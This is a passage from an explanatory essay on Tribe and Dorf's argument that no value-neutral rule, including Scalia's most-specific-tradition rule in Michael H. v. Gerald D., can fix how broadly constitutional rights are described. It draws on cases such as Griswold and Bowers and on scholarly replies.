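# The Tribe–Dorf argument that no neutral rule can fix the level of generality

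## Why it matters how broadly a right is described

In American constitutional law, the level of generality of a right is how broadly a court describes it. A court can usually describe the same decision narrowly or broadly, and that choice can settle the next case. In *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, Tribe and Dorf (1990) argued that the choice always involves a value judgment and that no mechanical rule avoids it.

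Tribe and Dorf's opening example is the Supreme Court's *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965). Connecticut made it a crime to use any drug or instrument to prevent conception, punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. In November 1961, Estelle Griswold, who directed the state's Planned Parenthood League, and Dr. Buxton, a professor at the Yale Medical School, ran a center in New Haven where they advised married couples on contraception and prescribed it. Police arrested them ten days after the center opened, and a court convicted them as accessories and fined each $100. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions 7–2, according to Annenberg Classroom, and recognized a constitutional right to privacy for the first time.

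The right protected in *Griswold* could be described narrowly, as a right to use contraception, or broadly, as a right to make a range of decisions about having children. Suppose a woman then challenges a ban on abortion. The narrow description does little to help her, since abortion is not contraception. Under the broad one, her claim falls within a right that the Court has already recognized. The Court faced that case in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and ruled for the woman, but it overruled *Roe* in 2022. Tribe and Dorf make the general point that the more abstractly a court states the right it has already protected, the more likely a new claim is to fall within it.

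There are more than two ways to describe the right. Justice William Douglas, in his opinion in *Griswold*, wrote of marital privacy, which covers more than contraception but excludes single people. Seven years later, in *Eisenstadt v. Baird*, the Court extended the protection to unmarried people, and the right was no longer described in terms of marriage.

### Fundamental rights and earlier cases

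A fundamental right is one that government may limit only for a compelling reason. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and a law subject to it usually fails. Most other laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, a far easier test to pass. Labeling a right "fundamental" therefore strongly influences the outcome of a case, often before anyone has weighed the government's reasons.

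The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, lists some of these rights, including freedom of speech, freedom of religion and protection from unreasonable searches. Others appear nowhere in the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to take away a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and judges have long read "liberty" there to mean more than freedom from physical restraint. This reading is called substantive due process. In the 1920s the Court relied on the same clause to protect such unlisted rights as a parent's choice of a private school and the teaching of German.

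The justices in *Griswold* already disagreed about whether judges should enforce rights the Constitution does not list. Justice Arthur Goldberg, who agreed with the majority, cited the Ninth Amendment, under which the listing of certain rights is no ground for denying others "retained by the people". The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Griswold v. Connecticut* (2024) recounts that the two dissenters thought the Connecticut law "uncommonly silly" but found nothing in the Constitution to invalidate it. In their view, the people who disliked the law should have persuaded their legislators to repeal it.

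Rights listed in the Constitution raise the problem too. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a "speedy" trial. Tribe and Dorf imagine a defendant who cannot post bail and waits three years in jail for a murder trial because the courts are busy. The amendment doesn't specify a number of months, so a judge who rules for the defendant has to decide what the right covers, much as the judges in *Griswold* had to decide what "liberty" covers. Tribe and Dorf therefore use examples of both listed and unlisted rights.

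Judges mostly make such decisions by reasoning from earlier cases, or precedent. A court's opinion gives a result and the reasons for it, which lawyers call the rationale. The ruling settles the dispute in front of the court, but it doesn't settle how far the right extends. Opinions are limited in length, and the Constitution confines federal courts to actual disputes, so the judges in *Griswold* had no occasion to say what they would do about abortion. A later judge must first decide what the earlier case stood for, then decide whether the new claim comes under it.

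How broadly a right is described matters more than an outsider might expect. According to Tribe and Dorf, only a small fraction of a typical twentieth-century opinion on the better-known clauses dealt with the constitutional text. The rest was mainly argument about earlier decisions, and that argument often relied chiefly on competing descriptions of a right.

### *Michael H. v. Gerald D.*

The dispute that prompted the article came from *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a Supreme Court case about a family. Justice Antonin Scalia's lead opinion called the facts, "we must hope, extraordinary". Carole D. married Gerald D. in 1976. Two years later she began an affair with a neighbor, Michael H., and in May 1981 she gave birth to a daughter, Victoria. The birth certificate named Gerald as the father, but blood tests showed a 98.07 percent probability that Michael was. During Victoria's first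 three years, she and her mother lived at times with Michael, who presented Victoria as his daughter, at times with Gerald, and at times with another man. Carole returned to Gerald in June 1984.

After trying to visit Victoria and being refused, Michael sued in November 1982 to establish that he was her father and to win visiting rights. Under a California rule dating from 1872, the child of a wife living with her husband was conclusively a child of the marriage, unless the husband was impotent or sterile. By the 1980s the husband could challenge this with blood tests within two years of the birth, and so could the wife if the natural father had filed a sworn statement acknowledging the child. The natural father could not bring a challenge himself. At one point Carole signed an agreement that Michael was the father, but the next month she left him and told her lawyers not to file it. The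 California courts ruled for Gerald without a trial on paternity. Michael took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that his bond with Victoria was part of the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment.

The main opinions all consulted tradition but disagreed about which tradition to consult. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, would have asked whether American society has historically protected "parenthood" as an interest, and he thought the answer "too clear for dispute". Scalia asked more narrowly about the rights of a natural father whose child's mother is married to another man. He knew of no case, old or new, that had given such a father parental rights over a child whom the married couple wished to raise. The older law had protected the marriage against this sort of claim. Michael had a protected interest, which California had to justify overriding, under Brennan's description but not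 under Scalia's.

Scalia defended his choice in footnote 6 of his opinion. He asked why one should stop at "parenthood" rather than go on to "family relationships", "personal relationships", or even "emotional attachments in general". In his view, Brennan had no basis for the level he picked. Scalia claimed to have one, the most-specific-tradition rule. Under this rule, judges should refer to the "most specific level" at which they can find a relevant tradition "protecting, or denying protection to, the asserted right". If there had been no tradition either way about the fathers of children conceived in adultery, the Court would have moved up a level and reasoned from the traditions about natural fathers in general.

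Scalia's reason was that general traditions offer such imprecise guidance that they "permit judges to dictate rather than discern the society's views". He added that anyone who rejected his rule should at least announce another. Brennan objected that the couples in *Griswold* would have lost under the rule, because no tradition specifically protected the use of contraceptives. Scalia answered that to decide for Michael, Brennan would have to acknowledge a long-standing and still living tradition of withholding the right and then override it, which the Court had not done in *Griswold*.

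Michael lost by five votes to four, but only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined Scalia's footnote. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy joined all of Scalia's opinion except that footnote. O'Connor explained that the footnote's method might not fit the Court's past decisions. One of her examples was *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court struck down a ban on interracial marriage without using the most specific description available. She did not want to "foreclose the unanticipated" by committing the Court to a single kind of historical analysis. Justice John Paul Stevens supplied the fifth vote for the result on other grounds. Brennan, Thurgood Marshall, Harry Blackmun and Byron White dissented.

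Two of the nine justices supported the rule. It still drew attention because, unlike earlier attempts, it set out a procedure for choosing the level of generality. Cook (1991), in *Footnote 6*, described it as perhaps the most comprehensive attempt to define the limits of modern substantive due process.

### Why neutrality was the prize

The concern behind the footnote dates back to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court read "liberty" to include freedom of contract and struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The Court continued to strike down economic laws on such grounds until the late 1930s. When it later began to protect decisions about sex and family under the same word, critics could ask what had changed. Tribe and Dorf ask why a woman's choice about continuing a pregnancy should count as fundamental when a worker's choice to accept a wage below four dollars an hour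 does not. The Constitution mentions neither. If the only answer is that judges now prefer the first, unelected officials are overruling elected ones based on a preference.

The best-known demand for something better came from Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, in a lecture at Harvard in April 1959. The Court had recently come under attack, first in the South over *Brown v. Board of Education*, its 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and then more widely over decisions in favor of Communists. Wechsler was replying to the eminent judge Learned Hand. *Neutral Principles*, an account of the episode on a New York University law school site, reports that Hand had used the same lecture series in 1958 to criticize judicial activism, including *Brown*.

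Wechsler (1959), in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, argued that courts have the power to strike down laws but must not act as "a naked power organ". They must base decisions on reasons that reach beyond the immediate result, and judges should test those reasons on other cases, preferably ones in which the opposite side would benefit. Someone who disapproves of a ruling merely because it helped a labor union has no answer to someone who approves of it for the same reason. As an example of failure, Wechsler cited the Court before the late 1930s, which upheld national power when Congress used it against labor and denied it when Congress tried to use it to help labor.

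One of Wechsler's complaints was, in substance, about the level of generality. The opinion in *Brown* concentrated on education, but the Court then extended the ruling to beaches, bath houses, golf courses, parks and public transportation in a series of unexplained orders. Wechsler said that he did not know, and his audience could not know, whether the principle was that segregated schooling is unequal or that all racial segregation by the state is invalid.

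Herbert Wechsler accepted that constitutional cases involve a choice among competing values. He preferred to read the Bill of Rights as an affirmation of special values rather than as a set of rules with limits fixed by an earlier century. But he required judges to give general reasons for their choice and to stand by those reasons.

Robert Bork, later a federal judge, thought that applying a principle consistently was not enough, because a judge could still have picked it, or drawn its boundaries, to suit a personal preference. In a lecture at Indiana University, published as Bork (1971), *Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems*, he argued that judges may use only principles that they can derive, define and apply neutrally. Harrison (2013), a legal scholar and former Bork clerk, explains in *Robert Bork, Judicial Creativity, and Judicial Subjectivity* that by "neutrally" Bork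 meant without bringing in the judge's own conception of the good. Defining a principle includes saying how broad it is, so under Bork's requirement judges must also choose the level of generality neutrally. To meet this requirement, he looked to the Constitution's words, structure and history.

Ten years later, Brest (1981), then a law professor at Stanford, argued that nobody could meet this requirement. Because of "the indeterminacy and manipulability of levels of generality", he wrote, the Court has to make value choices whenever it infers a fundamental right from past cases and practices. He also used the point against originalists such as Bork, who held that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when adopted. The framers of the Fourteenth Amendment had specific views about segregation, and a judge who followed those views would have to give up *Brown*. Bork wanted to keep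 *Brown*, so he had to read the amendment's idea of equality more broadly than its framers applied it. This raised the question of how much more broadly to read it, and on what neutral ground. Footnote 6, written eight years after Brest's article, can be read as an attempt to answer that kind of question.

Tribe and Dorf published their reply to the footnote in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in the fall of 1990. Laurence Tribe held a chair in constitutional law at Harvard, and Michael Dorf was a law clerk to Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Tribe had argued *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) before the Supreme Court on behalf of Michael Hardwick, who was challenging Georgia's law against sodomy, and had lost. The article discloses his part in the case. The majority asked whether the Constitution confers "a fundamental right upon homosexuals to engage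 in sodomy" and answered no. Blackmun, dissenting, said the case was about "the right to be let alone". Scalia's footnote cites the majority's approach as a precedent for his own. The Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003.

### Three senses of "neutral"

By 1990 lawyers had been arguing about neutrality for three decades without always meaning the same thing by it. Three senses need separating.

A rule is neutral in application if judges apply it the same way no matter who benefits. For example, a judge who tests an adulterous father's claim against the narrowest tradition also tests a devout churchgoer's claim that way.

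A level of generality is neutral in derivation if the interpreter reaches it without relying on their own view of what is good. For example, a judge's choice of level is neutral in this sense if it is based on a count of old state statutes and a judge with opposite politics would have reached the same level from that count.

A rule is neutral in justification if someone can defend it without relying on any contested value. For example, "choose the narrower description, because elected legislatures should decide doubtful questions" fails this test because the defense ranks democratic choice above limits on it. Harrison observes that a reasonable person could have written the same Constitution while considering either democratic choice or the limits on it fundamental.

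A rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another. A judge might always choose the broadest description of a right because she likes the results, yet apply that rule evenly, in which case it is neutral only in its application. A lower-court judge might follow a rule requiring narrow descriptions only because a higher court has ordered it. That judge does not rely on a personal view of the good to choose the level of generality, but anyone who defends the rule may still have to take a side in disputes about democracy.

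Wechsler asked chiefly for neutrality in applying principles, while Bork also wanted neutrality in deriving them. Scalia's position is a little less clear, because "value-neutral" is Tribe and Dorf's description of his method, and the word "neutral" does not appear in footnote 6. He complained there that judges who choose a general tradition decide arbitrarily and substitute their own views for society's, which is a complaint about derivation.

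## Tribe and Dorf's argument, step by step

Tribe and Dorf spread their argument over some fifty pages and do not number its steps. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. The Constitution's text and the decided cases leave open how broadly to describe the rights they protect.
2. The settled cases fit more than one general description.
3. Descriptions that fit the settled cases can give opposite answers to a new claim.
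4. Logic does not choose among these descriptions, and it excludes far fewer of them than common sense does.
5. An instruction to choose the most specific description does not settle the matter, because specificity has no single scale.
6. Whatever does settle it comes from outside the settled cases and involves a judgment of value.

If all six premises hold, a judge who claims to have found the level of generality by a value-neutral method has made a value choice without admitting it. The "speedy" trial example supported premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 together state the problem of underdetermination, and the main evidence for them is *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). Premise 6 needs its own argument, because a person can choose between two options without judging which is better.

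### One line of cases, two questions

Georgia's sodomy law applied to partners of any sex, but Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, confined the question to homosexuals. He then sorted the earlier decisions by subject. Two from the 1920s concerned child rearing and education, and later ones concerned family relationships, procreation, marriage, contraception and abortion. White acknowledged one broader right behind the contraception and abortion decisions, the right to decide whether to have a child. Hardwick's conduct fit none of these categories, so he lost.

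Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, read the same decisions as examples of a more general right. He thought the case was no more about sodomy than *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) had been about watching obscene movies. He started with "the right to be let alone", which Tribe and Dorf consider useless for deciding cases because a judge would still have to ask what people may do when let alone, and whether they may harm others. Tribe and Dorf prefer the narrower right that Blackmun went on to state, an interest in controlling the nature of one's intimate associations, which covers Hardwick's conduct.

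Tribe had represented Hardwick, yet he and Dorf concede that each side ended with an "at least arguably reasonable" description of the precedents. The two sides agreed on who had won the earlier cases but not on what those cases were examples of, so they asked different questions about Hardwick.

Neither description fits perfectly. Tribe and Dorf suggest that the majority may have had the traditional nuclear family in mind, but point out that the Court had also protected unmarried people's access to contraceptives and an extended family's right to live together. In *Finding Rights Specifically*, Safranek and Safranek (2007) reply that the dissent's description is open to the same objection as the right to be let alone, since a right of intimate association might also protect spousal abuse or using heroin with a partner. A judge can meet both complaints by adding qualifications, but each qualification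 is another decision about how broadly to describe the right.

The same disagreement recurred in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the Court overruled *Bowers*. The majority described the right as one of liberty and the dissenters as one of homosexual sodomy. Safranek and Safranek observe that the rival descriptions resembled those of 1986 but the outcome was the opposite. The Court had decided other relevant cases in the seventeen years between, which complicates the comparison, but it is still hard to argue that the older precedents dictated either result. Bird (2019), in *Challenging the Levels of Generality Problem*, finds the pattern again in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the same-sex marriage case. One side said the couples wanted the Court to create a new right to same-sex marriage, and the other said they wanted the existing right to marry.

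### What logic leaves open

Tribe and Dorf ask how much earlier decisions can determine about later ones. They borrow a comparison from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who likened judges to people writing a chain novel, in which each writer has to continue a story that others began. In Dworkin's comparison, a good judgment fits earlier decisions as a good chapter fits the chapters before it.

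More than one chapter may fit. In Charles Dickens's original manuscript of *Great Expectations*, Pip never wins Estella, the woman he loves. Dickens published a version that unites them after the novelist Edward Bulwer Lytton advised a happier ending. Later critics have tended to prefer the first ending, and George Bernard Shaw restored it in a 1937 edition, moving the other to a postscript. Both endings are consistent with the chapters before them, so readers who prefer one rely on a view from outside the novel about what makes a novel good.

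Tribe and Dorf read *Roe v. Wade* in the same way. *Griswold* and *Eisenstadt*, the contraception cases, can be read as protecting a freedom to avoid motherhood, which *Roe* extends past conception. The *Roe* dissenters instead treated conception as the start of a separate matter that legislators may regulate. The contraception cases are consistent with both readings.

Tribe and Dorf use some deliberately silly endings to answer the obvious objection that, although two endings may fit, most do not. In one, space aliens eat Pip and Estella. In another, Pip emigrates to Bolivia to become a shepherd. In a third, the last chapter is Tribe and Dorf's own article, translated into Swedish. The earlier chapters don't logically exclude any of these. Readers reject them because nearly everyone shares some convictions about what a novel should be like, whereas people differ over whether sad endings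 are better than happy ones. Tribe and Dorf call this a difference of degree.

Tribe and Dorf make the same point about law. Suppose *Griswold* had gone the other way and married couples had no right to use contraceptives. Abortion might still be protected, although such a ruling would seem to exclude it. In a 1986 abortion case, Justice John Paul Stevens called the decision after conception more serious than the one before it, which suggests a way to protect only the later decision. Tribe and Dorf joke that the justices may secretly follow a rule that fundamental rights must begin with a vowel, so that abortion qualifies and contraception does not. The rule fits those results, but everyone would call it arbitrary because first letters are irrelevant. Yet people's ideas of relevance have changed. Courts in colonial Salem treated unusual growths on a defendant's body as evidence of witchcraft.

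Safranek and Safranek object to treating relevance as a product of culture. They note that legal systems around the world punish many of the same acts, so people must be able to recognize relevant features that are more than local custom. They may be right, but premise 4 still holds. It is only that logic and the earlier opinions do not supply a standard of relevance, and even an objective standard would come from outside those opinions. The objection bears more on premise 6, since a judge who correctly recognizes that a feature matters may not be expressing a preference.

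Tribe and Dorf concede that precedent and widely shared values together rule out many descriptions. They say the difficulty arises when people appeal to values that others do not share, and that such appeals are available in "any interesting case". They don't defend this last claim, but it is nearly true by definition, since a question on which everyone agreed would seldom reach the Supreme Court. The argument is therefore best read as applying to contested claims, not to every application of a right.

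### The comparison with mathematics

Unlike novelists, who need not justify their endings inside the novel, judges must argue in their opinions that the result fits the earlier cases. Tribe and Dorf turn to mathematical proof to see whether this duty to give reasons removes the looseness. They draw on Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics who held that proofs become more rigorous as mathematicians confront them with counterexamples.

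Their example is the theorem that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees. One step of the proof relies on Euclid's fifth postulate, an assumption about parallel lines that holds on a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle can have one corner at the north pole and two on the equator. The two angles at the equator are right angles, which already add up to 180 degrees, so the angle at the pole brings the total above 180.

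A mathematician might deny that the figure on the globe is a triangle. Lakatos called this move monster-barring. It saves the theorem by definition, and no one learns anything from it. Tribe and Dorf's legal parallel is *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), in which the Court let a taxpayer challenge federal spending on religious education, but only because Congress had used its power to tax and spend. In 1982 the Court turned away other taxpayers because the government had given away property under a different clause. Tribe and Dorf object that taxpayers may lose more when the government gives away property than when it spends money. Similarly, a judge who says the contraception cases are irrelevant to abortion because they concerned the time before conception has asserted a level of generality without arguing for it.

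Exception-barring is a more careful response. The mathematician restates the theorem to cover all triangles except those on a sphere. The new statement may be true, but no one has identified which step of the proof failed, so other exceptions may turn up. Courts do something similar when they keep the results of earlier cases and discard the reasons.

Tribe and Dorf's main example is *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Two Native Americans lost their jobs for using peyote, an illegal drug that their religion required in its rituals, and the state refused them unemployment benefits. To rule against them, the Court had to explain *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which had excused Amish children from school after the eighth grade. Scalia's majority opinion treated *Yoder* as a case about religion combined with the right of parents to direct their children's education. According to Tribe and Dorf,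 the Court in *Yoder* had relied on the lack of any state interest strong enough to override the religious claim. Scalia's description still explains why the Amish won, but it replaces the original reason, which might have helped the peyote users.

Lakatos preferred a third method, lemma-incorporation. A lemma is a step in a proof. The mathematician finds the step that failed and adds it to the theorem as a condition. For example, a theorem about triangles becomes "on any surface where the fifth postulate holds, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees." This preserves the proof and makes clear where it applies.

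Mathematicians assume their postulates and work out what follows from them, while lawyers argue about whether their starting assumptions are true. Tribe and Dorf imagine two justices, B and W, talking before the Court has agreed to hear *Bowers*. B thinks the privacy cases establish a right to control one's intimate associations. W offers homosexual sodomy as a counterexample. If this were mathematics, B would have to go back and look for the faulty step. In law, B can reply that the Constitution protects this conduct too, so W has found no counterexample. No one can make a similar reply about a triangle on a globe, because its angles plainly add up to more than 180 degrees.

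The outcome of a settled case can show that a description is wrong, but a new claim cannot be used this way because its outcome is still in dispute.

### Sixteen descriptions of one case

The following example, written for this report and not taken from the article, shows how far settled cases narrow the options.

Suppose a court has protected an act with four features: it involved a married couple, took place at home, came before conception, and was about having children. A description of the right can include or omit each feature, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible descriptions. Each covers any act that has all the features it includes, so all 16 fit the case. They range from a description that includes all four features, and covers only acts that have all four, to one that includes none and therefore covers every act.

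The court then protects unmarried people whose act has the other three features. Any description that lists "married couple" now fails, because it leaves out an act the court has protected. That removes half the descriptions and leaves 8.

The next step is to consider a new claim about having children, but one where the act takes place outside the home and after conception. An abortion at a clinic is an example.

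| Features listed in the description | Does it cover the new claim? |
|---|---|
| None (protects everything) | Yes |
| About having children | Yes |
| At home | No |
| Before conception | No |
| At home, before conception | No |
| At home, about having children | No |
| Before conception, about having children | No |
| At home, before conception, about having children | No |

Two of the eight descriptions cover the claim, but one of them is the empty description, which no court would accept. The claimant therefore depends on the other, which is an ordinary description and fits both settled cases as well as the competing descriptions do.

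The count of six to two is no reason to reject the claim, because it depends on which features someone chose to list. If we add a fifth feature that both protected acts have and the new one lacks, the number of fitting descriptions doubles to 16, but still only 2 cover the claim. If all three acts share the fifth feature, 4 of the 16 cover the claim.

Cases that claimants lost also rule out some descriptions. Suppose the court has refused to protect someone who grew a banned drug at home. That act has only one of the listed features, "at home". The empty description and the description "at home" would both protect it, so the decision rules out both. Of the six descriptions that remain, one, "about having children", covers the new claim, and the other five exclude it. The settled cases have eliminated the absurdly broad description but still allow either answer on the new claim.

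Actual disputes have many more than four features. Bird writes of a "nearly limitless number" of versions of a right, each keeping some facts of the case and dropping others. The example also joins features only with "and". A judge could use "or" as well, describing a right as covering acts that either take place at home or concern having children, which would add to the total.

A judge who always picks the longest list of features that fits will choose "at home, before conception, about having children" and reject the claim. Anyone could apply this rule mechanically once the features were fixed. Under Scalia's rule, a judge instead starts from the new claim and searches for a tradition that deals with it.

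### No single scale

Under the most-specific-tradition rule, a judge who finds no tradition on the exact claim moves up to a more general description of the act. But if the act has four features, dropping one can produce four different descriptions with three features each. None is more specific than the others, since each covers some acts that the others leave out. Dropping two features gives six descriptions, again with none more specific than the others. If one description leads to a tradition that protects the act and another at the same level leads to a tradition that forbids it, the judge cannot tell from the rule which one to follow.

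One description is clearly more specific than another when it covers only part of what the other covers and nothing else. Many pairs of descriptions, including the two in *Bowers*, are not related in this way. The dissent's right to control intimate associations seems broader than the majority's right because it protects Hardwick and the majority's does not. Tribe and Dorf then consider a woman who wants to use a sperm bank or hire a surrogate mother. For her, the majority's right is broader, because it protects both choices as decisions to have a child, while the dissent's right protects neither, since they don't involve an intimate association.

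Tribe and Dorf ask why the next more general category after fathers of children conceived in adultery should be natural fathers in general, as Scalia assumed. A judge could instead leave out the parent's sex and look at how the law treats both mothers and fathers of such children. Or a judge could leave out the mother's husband and look at unmarried fathers whose child's mother was not married to someone else. They also ask whether laws are more or less specific than social attitudes, and whether attitudes about gender are more specific than attitudes about religion. They borrow Scalia's remark from another case to compare this exercise to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy."

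The choice can decide a case. The Court in *Roe* found no longstanding tradition of making abortion illegal, so a judge following footnote 6 would have to look to a more general tradition. Tribe and Dorf see two candidates, neither of which is obviously more specific than the other. The tradition concerning women's reproductive freedom in general would favor a right to abortion after *Eisenstadt*. The tradition concerning harm to fetuses, which includes laws that make it a crime for someone other than the mother to kill one, would count against the right.

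Cook disputes the premise of this example. Before *Roe*, he writes, only four jurisdictions could be said to have legalized abortion, so there was a specific tradition against it and the judge had no need to move to a more general level. If he is right about the history, *Roe* is a poor illustration, but the logical point still holds for any claim on which there is no specific tradition.

Tribe and Dorf argue that even *Michael H.* was such a case. Scalia described Michael as the natural father of a child conceived in adultery. No one objects that this description omits the color of his hair, but it also omits his long relationship with Carole and his part in Victoria's early life. According to the Supreme Court, he had lived with them for about eight months in Los Angeles when he was not away on business, and a court-appointed psychologist had recommended that he continue seeing the child.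 A more specific description would include these facts, but Tribe and Dorf doubt that any tradition addresses them all, so a judge must leave something out. Scalia left out the father's relationship with his child and Brennan left out the adultery, and Tribe and Dorf think neither choice was better justified than the other.

Cook's reply is the best answer to this part of the article. He agrees that specificity has no single dimension, but argues that traditions differ from precedents because their essential elements are often already defined. A court rarely says which of the many facts in a dispute mattered, while a legislature states the conditions under which its rule applies. Under the California rule, it made no difference whether another man had formed a bond with the child, so the tradition covers Michael on the fuller description too.

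Scalia's opinion supports Cook here, because Scalia did consider Michael's relationship with the child. He wrote that California law made the relationship irrelevant to paternity, and he looked for any tradition of giving parental rights to a man in Michael's position "at least where the natural father has established a relationship with the child". Tribe and Dorf seem to have assumed that a tradition must mention a fact to cover a case in which that fact occurs. That assumption is mistaken and weakens their claim that no tradition was on point.

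But Cook's reply does not show how to rank traditions by specificity. If a tradition can cover Michael without mentioning his care for Victoria, another can cover him without mentioning Carole's marriage. Michael pointed to one, reading four earlier decisions as protecting natural fathers who had built a relationship with their children. Scalia thought that those decisions rested on respect for the family as a unit, while White, in dissent, read them much as Michael did. The first tradition concerns children born to married women, and the second concerns fathers who have helped to raise their children. Michael's case falls under both, but each also covers cases that the other does not, so neither is simply more specific. A judge might still have good reason to prefer the first, which deals directly with a conflict between a natural father and a married couple, but that reason would concern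 which fact matters more, not which tradition is more specific.

Cook also admits that customs define their elements less clearly than statutes do. He considers a hypothetical state law against the artificial insemination of unmarried women. If there is no tradition on that exact subject, the next level might be artificial insemination in general, or the nuclear family, or the growing number of single-parent homes. He favors the first. But he explains "more specific" as meaning the tradition that best reflects the country's consensus on the issue. That is a different test from specificity, because a very broad tradition might reflect the consensus better than a narrow one.

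Safranek and Safranek defend the rule differently. They argue that the wording of the disputed statute fixes the description. The California statute dealt with children born to married women, so adultery was relevant and affection was not. They concede that there is no way to determine the "next most specific" level. In their version, if no tradition addresses the claim as the statute frames it, the judge upholds the statute instead of looking for that level.

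This repair removes the search that caused the trouble, but it lets the legislature whose law is under challenge define the right that the challenger may claim. It also fails to support the majority's description in *Bowers*. Georgia's statute did not mention homosexuals, so by this test the right at issue was everyone's right to engage in sodomy, and White described it too narrowly. Safranek and Safranek say that the plaintiff's own account of the claim is also relevant, which reopens the choice of description when that account differs from the statute. They fall back on a default rule in favor of legislatures, which needs its own defense.

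### The charge of concealment

Tribe and Dorf conclude that footnote 6 is worse than a failed attempt at neutrality. They say that it lets judges bring in values "surreptitiously" while claiming only to discover what is already present in society's traditions. A judge who openly says that marriage matters more than biological fatherhood invites an argument about it. A judge who says that one tradition is more specific than another appears to be reporting a measurement. (Disagreements about which traditions count at all add to the room for choice.)

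As evidence they cite footnote 4 of the same opinion, which O'Connor and Kennedy did join. Courts usually ask first whether a liberty is fundamental and then whether the government has a strong enough reason to limit it. Scalia called it strange to consider an act apart from its effect on other people. He compared this to asking whether there is a liberty to fire a gun when the gun was fired into someone's body. On Brennan's approach, he said, Michael would have had a protected interest even if he had conceived Victoria by rape.

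Tribe and Dorf reply that this method builds the government's justification into the description of the right. The right in *Roe* becomes a right to destroy a living fetus. The free-speech right in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which limited libel suits by public officials, becomes a right to libel an official. Few people would call either right fundamental, so a court that describes them this way decides the case before asking how strong the government's reasons are.

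Scalia's defenders think that the usual method has the opposite bias. Cook notes that once the Court calls an interest fundamental, it almost never finds the government's reasons sufficient, so the second step rarely changes the result. Safranek and Safranek go further and deny that general rights exist. They argue that someone may spend time in a public park, but not while drunk, naked or disruptive, and so the only right is one subject to all these conditions. This overlooks the purpose of the second step, which lets the government override a general right if it has a strong enough reason. Cook's point is harder to answer, because if a broad description usually decides the case for the claimant and a narrow one for the government, neither is a neutral starting point.

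Cook also asks which hidden values footnote 6 is supposed to contain "other than democracy", which he regards as the rule's chief merit. In his account, a tradition reflects choices that many communities have made over a long time, so a judge who follows it consults the nation's morality instead of a personal one. Because Cook is open about the value he relies on, the charge of concealment does little to weaken his defense, though it does apply to anyone who presents the rule as value-free. He claims that the rule is at least partly neutral in derivation, but he does not try to show that it is neutral in justification.

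Another of Tribe and Dorf's objections, which fits poorly with the rest, is that even a workable version of the rule would come close to abandoning the protection of individual rights. In *Cruzan* (1990), which concerned a woman in a vegetative state, Scalia used the *Michael H.* opinion to argue that federal courts had no business limiting state policy on the right to die. He suggested that citizens could rely on the Equal Protection Clause, which requires the majority to accept the same rules it imposes on others. Tribe and Dorf answer that a ban on burning flags applies to everyone but restrains only those who want to burn one.

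Yet if the most specific level does not exist, the rule is empty and cannot reliably lead to narrow rights. Other critics also disagreed about how strict the rule was. O'Connor worried that it was too confining, while Bork thought it too loose. Cook repeats a story that Bork wrote "Nino, tighten footnote 6" in Scalia's copy of his book.

Tribe and Dorf try to reconcile their objections by predicting that judges would apply the rule selectively, describing rights narrowly or broadly depending on how important they considered those rights. They offer little evidence for this beyond a 1989 abortion case in which Scalia criticized his colleagues for not stating a broader rule. Safranek and Safranek mention some later evidence, a 1992 article in which L. Benjamin Young argued that Scalia had not chosen the most specific tradition in a number of cases.

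### An imperfect constraint

Scalia's strongest answer is that a rule can be useful without a perfect scale if it settles some cases and narrows the argument in others, provided that the alternative is to let judges choose any level they like. Cook defends footnote 6 on this basis. He thinks *Michael H.* itself was an easy case. The presumption in favor of the husband had been the law for 500 years, and California had amended its version several times without abandoning it. In his view, no argument could turn that record into a tradition of rights for men like Michael.

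Cook also tests the rule on decisions that O'Connor had cited as possibly inconsistent with it. In *Turner v. Safley* (1987), the Court struck down a Missouri restriction on marriages by prisoners. The restriction departed from the state's earlier practice and from federal prison rules, so tradition at the most specific level either protected such marriages or was unclear. If it was unclear, a judge would have moved up to the right to marry in general and reached the same result as the Court. But Cook expects that a judge applying the rule to unmarried people's use of contraceptives in *Eisenstadt* would probably have decided the other way. If the rule sometimes produces results that judges don't welcome, it constrains them at least to some extent.

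His treatment of *Griswold* is less convincing. No other state had a law like Connecticut's, so he finds no specific tradition and moves up to marital privacy, which favors the couple. But he also reports that several states restricted the distribution of contraceptives in 1965. A judge could have moved up to that tradition instead and ruled for Connecticut. The rule narrowed the choice to two or three traditions but did not determine which one to use.

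Tribe and Dorf reject even this modest defense. They agree that judges should try seriously to control their biases, but they think a rule that disguises choices makes this harder. That is a claim about how judges behave, and the argument about scales does not prove it. Tribe and Dorf admit that their own proposal, which relies on the reasons given in earlier decisions, "does not eliminate judicial value-choice," and they recommend it because it limits choice more than footnote 6 does. Both sides therefore accept that an imperfect constraint can be worth having, but they disagree about which one constrains more.

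To settle that, someone would need to compare how often judges with opposite politics agree on the level when they follow the rule and when they do not. Neither Cook nor Tribe and Dorf offer such a comparison. Agreement would not be the only consideration. In the example with 8 descriptions, a rule of always choosing the longest list would leave every judge who followed it with the same one option instead of 8, but it would also defeat every claimant whose act lacked even one of the three listed features.

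## Whether having to choose means making a value judgment

The first five premises of Tribe and Dorf's argument show that a judge must choose among several descriptions of a right, but not that the choice is a value judgment. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins from a shelf has chosen without judging either tin better. If a judge can choose a level of generality in a similar way, all five premises may be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 6, that whatever settles the level involves a value judgment.

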